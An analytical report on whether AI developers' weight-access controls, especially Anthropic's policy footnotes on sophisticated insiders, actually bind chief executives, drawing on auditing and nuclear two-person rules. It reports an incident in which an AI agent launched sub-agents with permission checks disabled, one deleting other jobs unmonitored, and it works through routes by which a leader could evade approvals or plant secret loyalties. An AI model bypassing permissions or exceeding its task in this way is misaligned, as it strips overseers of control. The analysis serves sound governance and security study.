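# Whether AI companies' published access controls apply to their founders and chief executives

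## What it takes for an access control to bind a chief executive

An access control is a rule, usually enforced by software, that determines who may open, copy or change something. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The trained models are the most sensitive things they protect with access controls. These companies say publicly that few staff can access their most valuable models, that systems log what those staff do and, in some cases, that access requires a second person's approval.

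It is less clear whether the rules constrain senior leaders, meaning founders, the chief executive and the executives who report to the chief executive. Senior leaders approve the security policy, choose the head of security and can often grant exceptions. They may also have the most to gain from escaping the rules. A chief executive with a private copy of a frontier model could run it with no safeguards and no colleagues watching. One who could interfere with training unobserved could give the model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Some analysts fear that executives would use AI in this way to seize power. The question matters even if you trust every current chief executive, because their successors inherit the same permissions.

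Most of the evidence is what companies publish, but a company may run stricter controls than it describes, since a detailed description would help attackers. It may also recommend a rule to others without promising to follow it. So if a policy omits the chief executive, that is good evidence about what the company has promised but weak evidence about the controls it actually uses.

### The basic controls

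Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, without the company's filters or monitoring. Weights are also easier to secure than most corporate secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights, which a company can keep on secured servers, with the techniques behind a model, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of researchers and executives. An approval rule can, at least in principle, stop a chief executive from copying a weights file, but it cannot take back what the executive already knows.

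Least privilege means that people get only the access their job needs, and only for as long as they need it. Someone who repairs the billing system, for example, should not have access to the model weights. Applied strictly, the principle would give a chief executive very little access, because running a company does not ordinarily involve copying model files.

Usage logging records who opened or copied what, and when. It prevents nothing by itself, but it helps if somebody reads the log and is free to act on it, and if the people it covers cannot edit the log or switch it off.

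Multi-party authorization, also called two-party authorization or two-person control, requires at least two people to approve an action. Anthropic has announced a version of it for its model weights. The rule makes theft harder because a lone thief, or an attacker with one stolen password, must recruit or deceive a second person.

An insider-risk programme combines vetting, monitoring and access limits to stop harm by people inside an organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place such programmes at the third of their five levels of protection, a level they judge likely to be achievable within recognisable corporate structures. In such structures, though, the people who run the programme report to the chief executive, perhaps through one or two managers.

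### What "binding" means

A control binds a person if they cannot violate it alone and cannot remove it or its enforcers without the consent of someone they do not command. For example, a rule requiring the head of security's approval to copy the model weights would delay but not bind a chief executive who can replace the head of security with someone more willing to approve.

Six questions settle most cases:

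1. Is the person within the rule's scope? A policy for "employees" may or may not reach a founder who sits on the board.
2. Does the person's action need another's approval, or do their own credentials suffice?
3. Who grants exceptions, for emergencies, special projects or named users?
4. Who appoints and removes the enforcers, meaning the security staff, the approvers and whoever reads the logs?
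5. Who can amend the rule?
6. Would anyone outside the person's command find out?

The questions about scope, approval and exceptions test whether the person can act alone. Those about enforcers and amendment test whether the person can remove the people or rules that would stop them. The list also includes outside detection because the other answers describe written rules, which a person can ignore if they expect nobody to find out. Outside detection is not strictly part of the definition, since a control could bind someone without anyone outside hearing of an attempt to get around it.

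Command is also a matter of degree. A board of directors formally stands above the chief executive, but a founder who holds most of the votes may be able to replace the board. A control that fails to bind can still be useful because it slows people down, creates witnesses, and means that somebody has to explain an act that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### Shopping for an approval

Some arithmetic makes the difference between two-party approval and binding easier to see. Suppose eight members of staff can approve access to the weights, the policy demands two approvals, and the chief executive counts as one of the two. The executive makes an improper request and needs one more approval. Each of the eight would refuse with probability 0.9, each decides independently of the others, and the executive may ask them all. All eight refuse with probability 0.9^8, about 0.43, so the chance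 that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57.

These are fairly upright colleagues, each of whom would turn the boss down nine times in ten, and the boss still gets the weights more often than not. If the executive's own approval does not count, so that two of the eight must agree, the calculation also has to remove the cases in which exactly one agrees:

1 − 0.9^8 − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9^7 ≈ 0.19.

The executive's chance of finding one willing person depends heavily on the size of the pool. With three possible approvers instead of eight, it is 27%, and with twenty it is 88%. Companies have ordinary reasons to want a large pool (holidays, illness, staff in several time zones), but each person they add raises the chance that someone will approve an improper request.

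A policy could count the executive's approval again but require the second approval to come from a particular person whom the executive cannot dismiss, such as an officer who answers to an outside body. The executive then has only one person to ask, so if that person also refuses nine times in ten, the chance of success falls from 57% to 10%. If the policy requires approval from both this person and one of the eight, and gives the executive no vote, the chance is about 6%.

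The 0.9 is an illustration, not a measurement, and the results are sensitive to it:

| Chance that each person refuses | One of eight must agree | Two of eight must agree | The one outsider must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 90% | 57% | 19% | 10% |
| 70% | 94% | 74% | 30% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 96% | 50% |

Two staff members are a better safeguard than one outsider only if each person refuses at least about 96% of the time. The outsider's advantage grows as refusal gets rarer, and staff who depend on the executive for their jobs will probably refuse the executive less often than they would refuse a colleague. A realistic comparison may therefore be between an outsider who refuses 90% of the time and staff who each refuse 70% of the time. The executive's chance of getting approval is then 10% with the outsider and 94% with the staff.

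The power to dismiss also defeats a limit on how many people the executive can ask. If the executive can replace the designated approver after each refusal, and each new approver has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one approves is 57% after eight appointments and 90% after twenty-two. The chance would be higher still in practice, because the executive would choose people more likely to approve.

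Independence is the least plausible of the assumptions. Eight people in one security team share managers, training and gossip. If they always decided alike, the chance would be 10% regardless of their number. But a shared outlook can also help the executive. A good pretext, such as a claim that the board has already cleared the request or that an intrusion is under way, would make all eight more likely to agree, so a lower row of the table would apply.

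The example also assumes that a refusal has no consequences for the executive, but the person who refuses may report the request. Suppose the executive asks people one at a time. If each person who refuses has a one-in-five chance of telling someone able to stop the attempt, the chance of getting an approval before any report drops from 57% to 33%. If half of them report, it drops to 18%, so a working reporting channel protects about as well as requiring a second approval. It may protect better, because an executive who expects a report may never ask. This all depends on where the report goes, since a report to a manager who answers to the chief executive changes very little.

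### Auditors and management override

Accountants faced this problem long before AI companies did, and call it management override. COSO, a joint committee of US accounting and finance bodies whose internal-control framework is widely used by companies, defines it as overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes, with the intent of personal gain or of making the organisation's results or compliance look better. Because the definition depends on purpose, an executive's improper override and a legitimate emergency exception could look identical in a log. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US profession's main membership body, subtitled its 2005 pamphlet for audit committees, *Management override of internal controls*, "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention".

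Auditors treat management override of controls as a fraud risk even when they have no grounds for suspicion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, and under its *AS 2110*, the fraud risks auditors identify should include management override. When they discuss how managers could commit and hide fraud, they are to set aside any belief that management is honest. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which takes effect for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, auditors also presume that the risk is present in all entities, though its level varies. According to the standard, auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees because managers are often in a position to override controls meant to prevent similar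 frauds by other employees.

That explanation applies to model weights almost word for word. So does the remark in PCAOB's *AS 2401* that management can direct employees to commit fraud or solicit their help, as the executive in the worked example does with the eight approvers. Automation does not remove the difficulty. The IAASB warns that automated controls may reduce accidental error but still let managers override them, for instance by changing the amounts a system posts automatically, and that this may leave little or no visible trace. A company that cites its approval software as proof that nobody can get around the rule has to explain who can change the software.

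Auditing deals with managers overriding controls mostly by having outsiders look for it. Whatever they think of the managers, auditors test journal entries (bookkeeping records), look for bias in accounting estimates and ask whether unusual transactions make business sense. The IAASB requires auditors to vary their procedures unpredictably, because people who know the usual checks can hide things from them. The PCAOB has them ask a company's internal auditors directly whether they know of any overrides. If auditors suspect fraud by managers, the IAASB requires them to report it to those charged with governance, normally the board, unless the law forbids it or everyone on the board is also a manager.

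The PCAOB notes that controls over override may be particularly important at smaller companies, where senior managers perform more of the controls themselves, and suggests that such a company might rely on closer oversight by the audit committee. A frontier developer with billions in revenue is not small, but it has the same weakness if a founder personally takes part in decisions about access. Override also doesn't require fraud. The Minnesota State Auditor's *Management Override*, guidance for local governments, describes people who escape controls through a strong personality, or because they have too many important things to do. It advises making clear that controls apply to every official, department head and employee.

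Financial auditing is a limited precedent. Auditors look for material misstatements in the accounts, and a chief executive who copied a set of model weights would not necessarily cause one. Even in their own field, auditors offer reasonable assurance, not certainty. But AI companies can still adopt auditing's starting presumption that leaders can get past controls, and its use of reviewers who do not work for those leaders.

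### The two-person rule and the president

US nuclear forces operate the best-known two-person control. It is meant to stop anyone working alone from performing an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon or its critical components, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). Hardware helps enforce the rule in missile silos, where a launch requires two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to *Two-man rule*, an online reference article from The President and the Bomb.

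The rule is stricter in two ways than simply requiring two signatures. Under safety rules that the Department of Defense issued in 1996 and has since replaced, both people had to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task at hand. Someone who approves a request without understanding it would not have qualified. The Air Force also wrote down its exceptions in advance. Crews may depart from the rule when a weapon's own safety rules specifically authorise it, or when an emergency immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon. A war exercise does not count as an emergency.

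None of this constrains the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for members of Congress, a president ordering a nuclear launch would normally confer with the secretary of defense and military leaders, choose an option, and prove his identity to the Pentagon with codes he carries on a card. The order would then go to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which would carry it out. The president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

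The two officers with their keys therefore do not check the president, because they are following the rule when they turn the keys on a valid order. The Department of Defense designs its safeguards to prevent *unauthorized* arming, launching or release, and a presidential order authorises a launch. Corporate security policies often use the same word. A policy against unauthorised access to model weights does not bind a person whose own approval counts as authorisation, however many approvals everyone else needs.

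Whether a company could justify a similar exemption depends partly on why the president has one. Planners built the nuclear launch system for speed because missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and those from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts therefore give the president less than ten minutes to decide. The exemption is still disputed, and some members of Congress and outside analysts accept it for a nuclear attack in progress but argue that a president considering first use would have time to consult. One bill on the Congressional Research Service's list would require the defense secretary to tell Congress before acting on a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war.

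A chief executive who wants a copy of the weights rarely, if ever, needs it within ten minutes. The closest case is probably an intrusion in progress, when somebody may have to move or lock the weights at once, but then it is the security engineers on duty who need emergency access.

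## Whom the documents count as an insider

A rule on access to model weights binds a chief executive only if it covers chief executives, and company documents can fail to clearly cover them in three ways. A document is silent when nothing in its wording bears on executives. It is ambiguous when one reasonable reading covers them and another does not. It contains an exclusion when its plain meaning puts them among the people the company does not commit to guarding against. Silence is weak evidence that a company meant to exempt executives, since few security policies list job titles. An exclusion is stronger evidence because it reflects a choice of wording.

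Anthropic's documents can be read unusually closely because the company defined insider risk in a public policy and its staff later argued about the meaning on a public forum. OpenAI and Google may use the term differently. The policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that Anthropic first published in 2023 and has revised many times. The revisions that matter here are *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic also publishes risk reports, including its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

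| Document | Words for people inside | Definition of an insider | Position of an executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.1, March 2025 | "internal employees", "insiders" | None | Ambiguous, probably protected against |
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | "internal employees", "insider" | Two kinds of insider risk, told apart by access | Excluded if able to request access to the systems that handle weights |
| Alignment Risk Update, April 2026 | "insiders", "employee" | Sophisticated insiders only, by access | Excluded on the same condition |
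| RSP 3.4, July 2026 | "employees and contractors", "insiders" | None | Ambiguous in the company's own plans |

The last column is inference from the wording. In none of these four documents does Anthropic state whether its own executives count as insiders.

### Employees, staff and insiders

In version 2.2, Anthropic uses the terms "employees", "staff" and "company personnel" without defining them. The glossary defines twelve terms, but not "insider".

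A chief executive on the payroll is an employee in the ordinary sense, so a rule for employees probably covers them. A founder who has given up their job but kept a board seat is a harder case. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to sharing its list of safety goals with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management with powers over board seats. Listing the board separately suggests that "employees" does not automatically include directors. But in a recommendation to the whole industry in the same version, "employees and contractors" includes the chief executive. Anthropic therefore seems to treat a chief executive as an employee, but not a director without a job at the company. This is a guide to how the company used these terms in 2026, and only a hint about what it meant a year earlier.

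Version 3.4 refers to malicious employees "and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees. The company also plans to look for concerning behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It would collect logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI search them for security threats, among other things. Because this plan covers people by what they do, whatever their rank, it is a better way to catch executives than a list of job titles. A founder who edits training data leaves the same kind of record as a junior engineer who does so. The plan would work less well against a founder who asks the engineer to make the edit, because their conversation may not count as a development activity.

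Where version 2.2 mentions executives by title, it describes them making decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and they may approve interim measures when the full safeguards are not ready. The security audits that Anthropic describes end with a report to management. This doesn't show that Anthropic thought executives harmless, since the passages on governance serve a different purpose from those on attackers. Still, although the policy mentions the chief executive many times, it never presents them as a possible source of risk.

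Under another footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic will follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, and will aim to clarify the wording in the next update. If staff disagreed about whether "internal employees" included the chief executive, the chief executive would be one of the two people who could decide. By version 3.4, Anthropic lists interpretation among the RSO's duties and no longer mentions the chief executive there.

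### The footnote of May 2025

Version 2.2 sorts models by the protection they need. Anthropic required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To meet the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal model weights.

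The text then lists attackers, including hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and "internal employees". Without the text that follows, this list would suggest that Anthropic undertook to protect the weights against its own people, including its chief executive.

In a footnote to the words "internal employees", Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic insider risk" but places the risk from sophisticated or state-compromised insiders outside the standard. The footnote defines basic insider risk as risk from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights, and sophisticated insider risk as risk from one who has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

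Insiders count as "sophisticated" here because of their access to the servers that hold the weights, not their skill. A founder who cannot write code is a sophisticated insider if allowed to request an hour's access to one of those servers, while a skilled security researcher with no way to get access is a basic insider.

Under these definitions, Anthropic promises to protect against an executive who has no access and cannot request it, but the standard does not commit to stopping one who has access or can request it. Nothing in the policy depends on seniority, and Anthropic does not publish who may request access, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies to the company's actual leaders.

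The definitions of basic and sophisticated risk also overlap, which is a drafting flaw. An executive who has no access today but could request time-limited access tomorrow fits the first definition because they have neither persistent nor time-limited access, and the second because they can request time-limited access. The sensible reading is that the ability to ask puts them in the excluded group, because otherwise the words "can request" would add very little. But the text does not strictly require that reading, and under the footnote on ambiguity the RSO or the chief executive would choose between the readings.

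The May 2025 definitions classify people by the access they hold themselves, but much of an executive's access runs through other people. An executive with no right to request access may be able to change groups by telling somebody to grant that right, and the definitions leave open whether such an executive already "can request" access. A chief executive with no access could also instruct an engineer who has it to copy the weights. Because the engineer takes the files and is a sophisticated insider, the theft is out of scope whichever group the chief executive belongs to. Auditors have a similar worry about managers who act through their staff.

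Being out of scope does not exempt anyone from the controls. The standard is a claim about which thieves Anthropic expects its defences to stop. A person outside that claim may still need a colleague's approval, leave entries in the logs and lose their job if caught. In a log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reproduces its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 security, and several of the measures apply to people who can request access: temporary permissions instead of standing ones, a written justification, another employee's approval, and monitoring of who opens the weights. Anthropic called those descriptions non-binding, but they show that it intended to restrict the people whom the later footnote excluded. The footnote removes the commitment that those restrictions would be enough to stop them.

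### What changed between versions 2.1 and 2.2

Six weeks before the footnote took this form, version 2.1 had a shorter footnote. Anthropic then promised robust controls to mitigate "most insider risk" and put only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" out of scope. That exclusion covered only people who were both highly sophisticated and under a state's influence. The new exclusion covers anyone who meets either condition, and it redefines sophistication as access.

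Version 2.2 removed from the standard people with access to the weights who act for themselves. A chief executive who copies a model for private advantage is a clear example. The exclusion in version 2.1 would not have applied, because no foreign state is involved, but the one in version 2.2 does if the executive can request access. The earlier wording was not a firm guarantee either, because "most insider risk" leaves room for some that Anthropic would not mitigate, and it did not specify which.

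Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 protections, so the company narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Anthropic may have changed the requirement because it found that it could not show protection against its own trusted staff, or because it read the fine print more carefully when it was about to apply the policy. The dates fit both explanations equally well.

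Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For the weapons threshold, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of users reaching a model without safeguards. It said that a universal jailbreak, a prompt or technique that defeats the safeguards for anyone who uses it, is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the fairly small number of employees who might be able to steal a model does not change the risk much. For the research-automation threshold, it argued that the threat generally comes from AI systems sabotaging work from inside, rather than from stolen weights.

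The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete. One insider who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model, so the number of possible thieves is a poor guide to the number of eventual users. Anthropic's point has to be that so few people could do this that the extra probability is small, which may well be right.

Neither argument covers an executive who wants the model for personal use. A chief executive running a private copy adds only one user or a small circle of users, which hardly affects the chance that thousands of amateurs will get help with a weapon. The danger is the private use itself, and Anthropic built its two thresholds around other harms. The exclusion follows from the harms the policy was meant to prevent, so it is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic considered misbehavior by a chief executive and decided to allow it.

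In its update log, Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. The change was short, but it meant the standard no longer required protection against theft by the people with the most direct access to the weights.

### Do a cloud provider's executives count?

The closest public examination of the definitions concerned a different set of executives. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver. He posted the essay on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centres would host its models.

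His argument starts from the list of attackers in scope, which includes corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude models for customers, so many of their data centres hold copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered an espionage team to take the weights, the team would have practically unlimited physical access to the machines. Someone could alter an access log or redirect a new server's traffic, and it is not very hard for a competent team to extract data from a machine in its possession. He concludes that Anthropic was not highly protected against corporate espionage teams at three of the world's largest companies, and so was in breach of its policy.

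The obvious exception to invoke was the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, but Habryka thought this would be a stretch because everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote in a public comment that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all the environments where its models run, with no exceptions for cloud providers. Habryka asked whether this meant that nobody could extract the weights, even with high-level backing inside Google, Microsoft or Amazon. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update excluding sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard everywhere and still exclude sophisticated insiders from it. But the public comment on its own would have led most readers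 to think that more was protected.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, then gave a longer defence of the exclusion. He considered the scenario out of scope, and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its present level. He thought the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition of insider threats was closer to his reading than to Habryka's. He also argued that people with authorised access are a natural category, because they are hard to defend against wherever they work and a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

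That last point holds for cloud staff and engineers, but it is weaker for a chief executive, who normally has authority over the vetting.

Habryka objected that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he and those he consulted had imagined 50 to 100. Suppose each person in the group has a one-in-10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt is then between 0.5% and 1% for 50 to 100 people, and between 18% and 26% for 2,000 to 3,000. Anthropic's changelog had justified the exclusion partly by the small number of capable employees, so a reading that makes the group about thirty times larger would undercut that justification. Head count is less informative about a chief executive, because there is only one and the worry is how few people would refuse them.

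Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's insiders would outnumber those at its partners. The footnote, however, refers to access to *systems that process* model weights, which a data-centre manager plainly has, whereas Karnofsky had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. He said that even after asking around he did not know why the footnote was worded as it was. He later commented that he counted partner employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorised access to the weights, among the attackers the standard covers. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls.

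An Anthropic employee defending the policy in public understood its main definition differently from its text. Habryka concluded that his original complaint stood, because if data-centre executives without authorised access are not sophisticated insiders, the standard promises protection against them. He doubted that this protection existed, and the exchange ended there.

The distinction between a system and the weights on it matters just as much inside Anthropic. The table applies both readings to five cases.

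| Person | Footnote as written | "Insider with authorised access to weights" |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with standing access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Chief executive with no access who may request it | Out of scope, most naturally | Unclear |
| Chief executive who can log in to a machine that runs the model but has no permission to open the weights | Out of scope | Protected against |
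| Chief executive with no access and no way to request it | Protected against | Protected against |
| Cloud-provider executive who can reach the machines without permission to open the weights | Depends on whether "insider" includes partners' staff | Protected against |

The word "authorised" raises the same problem here as it does with presidential launch orders. Under the narrower reading, a chief executive who can approve their own access can choose whether they belong to the excluded group.

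Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. These are one person's estimates about rivals, and they do not apply to Anthropic's own leaders, who have less reason to steal what they already control. He was 75% confident that a neutral referee would agree with him on what "insider" meant. When he wrote, the policy was ambiguous about partners' executives in the strict sense that informed people read the same footnote and reached opposite conclusions.

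Karnofsky said he would press for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. He also said the exchange had made him doubt that so much specific detail belonged in the policy.

### The exclusion in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it removed the list of attackers and its footnote. In version 3.4, the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections but does not say whom they are meant to stop. The changelog still lists the May 2025 change, but the main text does not exclude sophisticated insiders, so someone who read only the newer policy might think Anthropic had dropped the exclusion.

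In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that ASL-3 protections cover non-state actors and "unsophisticated insiders" but still exclude sophisticated insiders. The definition of the excluded group is the same as in 2025, including the phrase that had puzzled Karnofsky, about systems that process weights. Under the new terms, an executive who could request access tomorrow no longer falls into both groups, because Anthropic now defines only the sophisticated insider and everyone else is presumably unsophisticated.

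Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has changed, however. In 2025 it argued that its models did not warrant protection against these people. In April 2026 it wrote that defending against them, and against nation-state attackers, would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. The 2025 argument was about whether protection was needed, so a company could make it while having excellent defences that it preferred not to promise. In the 2026 statement Anthropic admitted a weakness, which a company has little reason to invent. It is fair to conclude that, in April 2026, Anthropic did not believe it could reliably stop a determined person with access to the weights, including an executive.

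Anthropic wrote the update to assess harm that the model might cause on its own initiative. The company set aside intentional misuse by people and did not try to assess its own leaders. The update covers weight security because a model might try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic still aimed its ASL-3 protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders. The company added that no frontier developer met the higher bar. It listed ten security controls, including two-party approval for access to weights, and redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any caveat concerns senior people. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to following the practices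 described in its risk reports or reporting noteworthy changes, so a decision to widen or narrow the exclusion should eventually become public.

The August report also shows that the people covered on paper can differ from those covered in practice. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by automated monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Because there was no monitoring record, staff learned of the incident from the deletions, and Anthropic cannot confirm its belief that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the company has since added controls that would very likely block the permission bypass, but its monitoring still does not reach all employees or all usage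 on sensitive clusters. The incident involved AI use, not a theft of weights, and the account does not give the employee's rank. Plainly including the chief executive in the definition of "employee" would not have helped, because the gap was in whose activity the system recorded.

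## Two-party approval and who can grant exceptions

If a chief executive counts as an employee, as Anthropic's later wording suggests, they need approval to access model weights under the rule the company published in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied Claude Opus 4, applies the rule to "any employee needing access to model weights". The employee must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a justification, and have a second party authorise the request at the time they make it. Access expires automatically after a limited period.

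This wording does not exempt senior people, but Anthropic does not state who can serve as the second party, whether the approver may report to the person asking, or who reviews the approvals afterwards.

The omission makes sense because Anthropic presents the rule as a defence against compromised accounts. Almost any honest second person, whatever their rank, is enough to guard against a thief with a stolen login. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things it still had to improve.

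Anthropic also calls the second approval "peer review", but a chief executive has no peers on the staff. By February 2026, Anthropic was using "a second employee" instead of "second party" in its risk report, where it also extended the rule to sensitive resources other than weights. If that wording is exact, every possible approver works for the chief executive. The company redacted a footnote to this control for public safety reasons, so it may have written more about approvers than outsiders can see.

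### Who may approve for whom

The table sets out what the published wording would allow if Anthropic had no stricter private rule.

| Who asks | Who approves | Allowed by the published wording? | Who appears in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Colleague on another team | Yes | Both |
| Engineer | The engineer's own manager | Nothing forbids it | Both |
| Manager | The manager's own subordinate | Nothing forbids it | Both |
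| Chief executive | Any employee with approval rights | Nothing forbids it | Both |
| Engineer | Chief executive | Unclear, because Anthropic does not list the approvers | Both |
| Engineer, on the chief executive's instruction | A second engineer, on the same instruction | Yes | The two engineers only |

A sensible private rule would confine approvals to a few security staff and bar people from approving their own manager's requests.

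Neither measure would help much in the last row's case, where the chief executive needs no account on the system because two engineers can satisfy the rule between them. The chief executive's instruction could come to light only if the engineer requesting access disclosed it in the written justification. A company could require people to name whoever told them to seek access. A junior employee would then at least have to choose between exposing the chief executive and writing something false.

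Two-party approval also depends on how carefully the second person checks each request. Anthropic has found a similar check to be weak in its coding tool, Claude Code, which usually asks the user to approve any command that is not on the user's list of allowed ones. In the February report, the company judged that this review was weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop being careful. Requests for model weights are rarer and more serious than requests to run a script, so approvers presumably check them more carefully. But an approver who has seen many legitimate requests will still find it hard to notice an illegitimate one.

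Later audits could catch improper approvals. Anthropic's security standard anticipates audits that test a sample of its controls in operation. If staff make 1,000 approvals in a year and one is improper, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. An auditor who also read every request from senior leadership would be certain to see it if the executive had made the request personally, but the chance would still be 5% if an engineer had made the request instead.

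### Why one approval may not be enough to take a copy

The time limit on permissions could constrain an executive more than the second approval does, if Anthropic combines it with a low enough limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Anthropic calls such limits egress bandwidth controls, and they work because the weight files are very large, at several terabytes.

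Copying a 2-terabyte model during a one-hour permission requires a connection of about 4.4 gigabits per second. If the connection were capped at 100 megabits per second, the copy would take about 44 hours and require 45 separate permissions, each with its own justification and approver. An executive who talked one colleague into one approval would still need 44 more, while security staff watched an unusual flow of data.

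These figures are illustrative because Anthropic publishes neither its cap nor how long a permission lasts. In May 2025 it described the controls as preliminary and hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief could hardly get the weights out before somebody noticed. The people who set the cap can also raise it, and the report does not identify them.

Bandwidth limits also don't restrict the use of a model on the company's own servers. An executive who wants answers without safeguards can seek an exception without moving the weights.

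### The exceptions Anthropic discloses

The most obvious exception to request is access to a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) used such models as a point of comparison when testing its classifiers, the separate AI systems that block dangerous answers. Outside testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, each spending an estimated 33 hours or more.

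Even the successful attacks usually produced less detail than a helpful-only model gave when asked directly. The helpful-only answers scored higher on seven of the eight questions and averaged about 7.0, against 4.8 for the attacks. Anthropic points out that part of this gap arose because testers moved on once they had a passing score. Access to the helpful-only model cuts the effort from 33 hours to almost none, so permission to use one is worth guarding almost as closely as the weights. The test results do not show who inside the company has that permission.

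Anthropic has disclosed several other departures from its normal controls:

| Exception | Who grants it, as published | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers whose answers some classifiers do not block | Anthropic, after manual vetting; no named approver | Monitoring continues, and Anthropic may switch the classifiers back on |
| Fine-tuning (further training of a model on chosen data) without the usual safety checks | Anthropic, case by case; no named approver | Only extremely low-risk uses that involve company personnel |
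| Internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is complete | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Temporary; the audit and another approval must follow within a reasonable period |
| Opting out of automated monitoring of Claude Code | The employee opts out; no named approver | A fairly small minority, for reasons such as customers' privacy |

Only the third row names an officer. It comes from Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of retired safety targets, where the company wrote that the RSO "can (and usually will)" allow the early deployment. This wording is useful because it shows that the exception is the normal route. Anthropic also promised to examine these decisions in its published risk reports, a check that few of the other exceptions have. It did not specify who would give the later approval, and it retired the whole goal in October 2026 for reasons unrelated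 to this power.

In the fine-tuning row, company staff get the exception partly because they work for the company. The rule is part of Anthropic's baseline standard and covers its fine-tuning products, where checks normally filter harmful data and test whether the model still behaves harmlessly. These checks would probably not catch a leader trying to instil a secret loyalty anyway, since the training data could look innocent.

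The monitoring opt-out matters more for leaders than its wording suggests. In February 2026, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. In a company of several thousand, it could have checked less, or nothing, for a few hundred people. Nobody outside the company knows whether they include any executives. Anthropic's privacy reason for the opt-out would apply to somebody who handles customer data, but that is not an obvious part of a chief executive's work.

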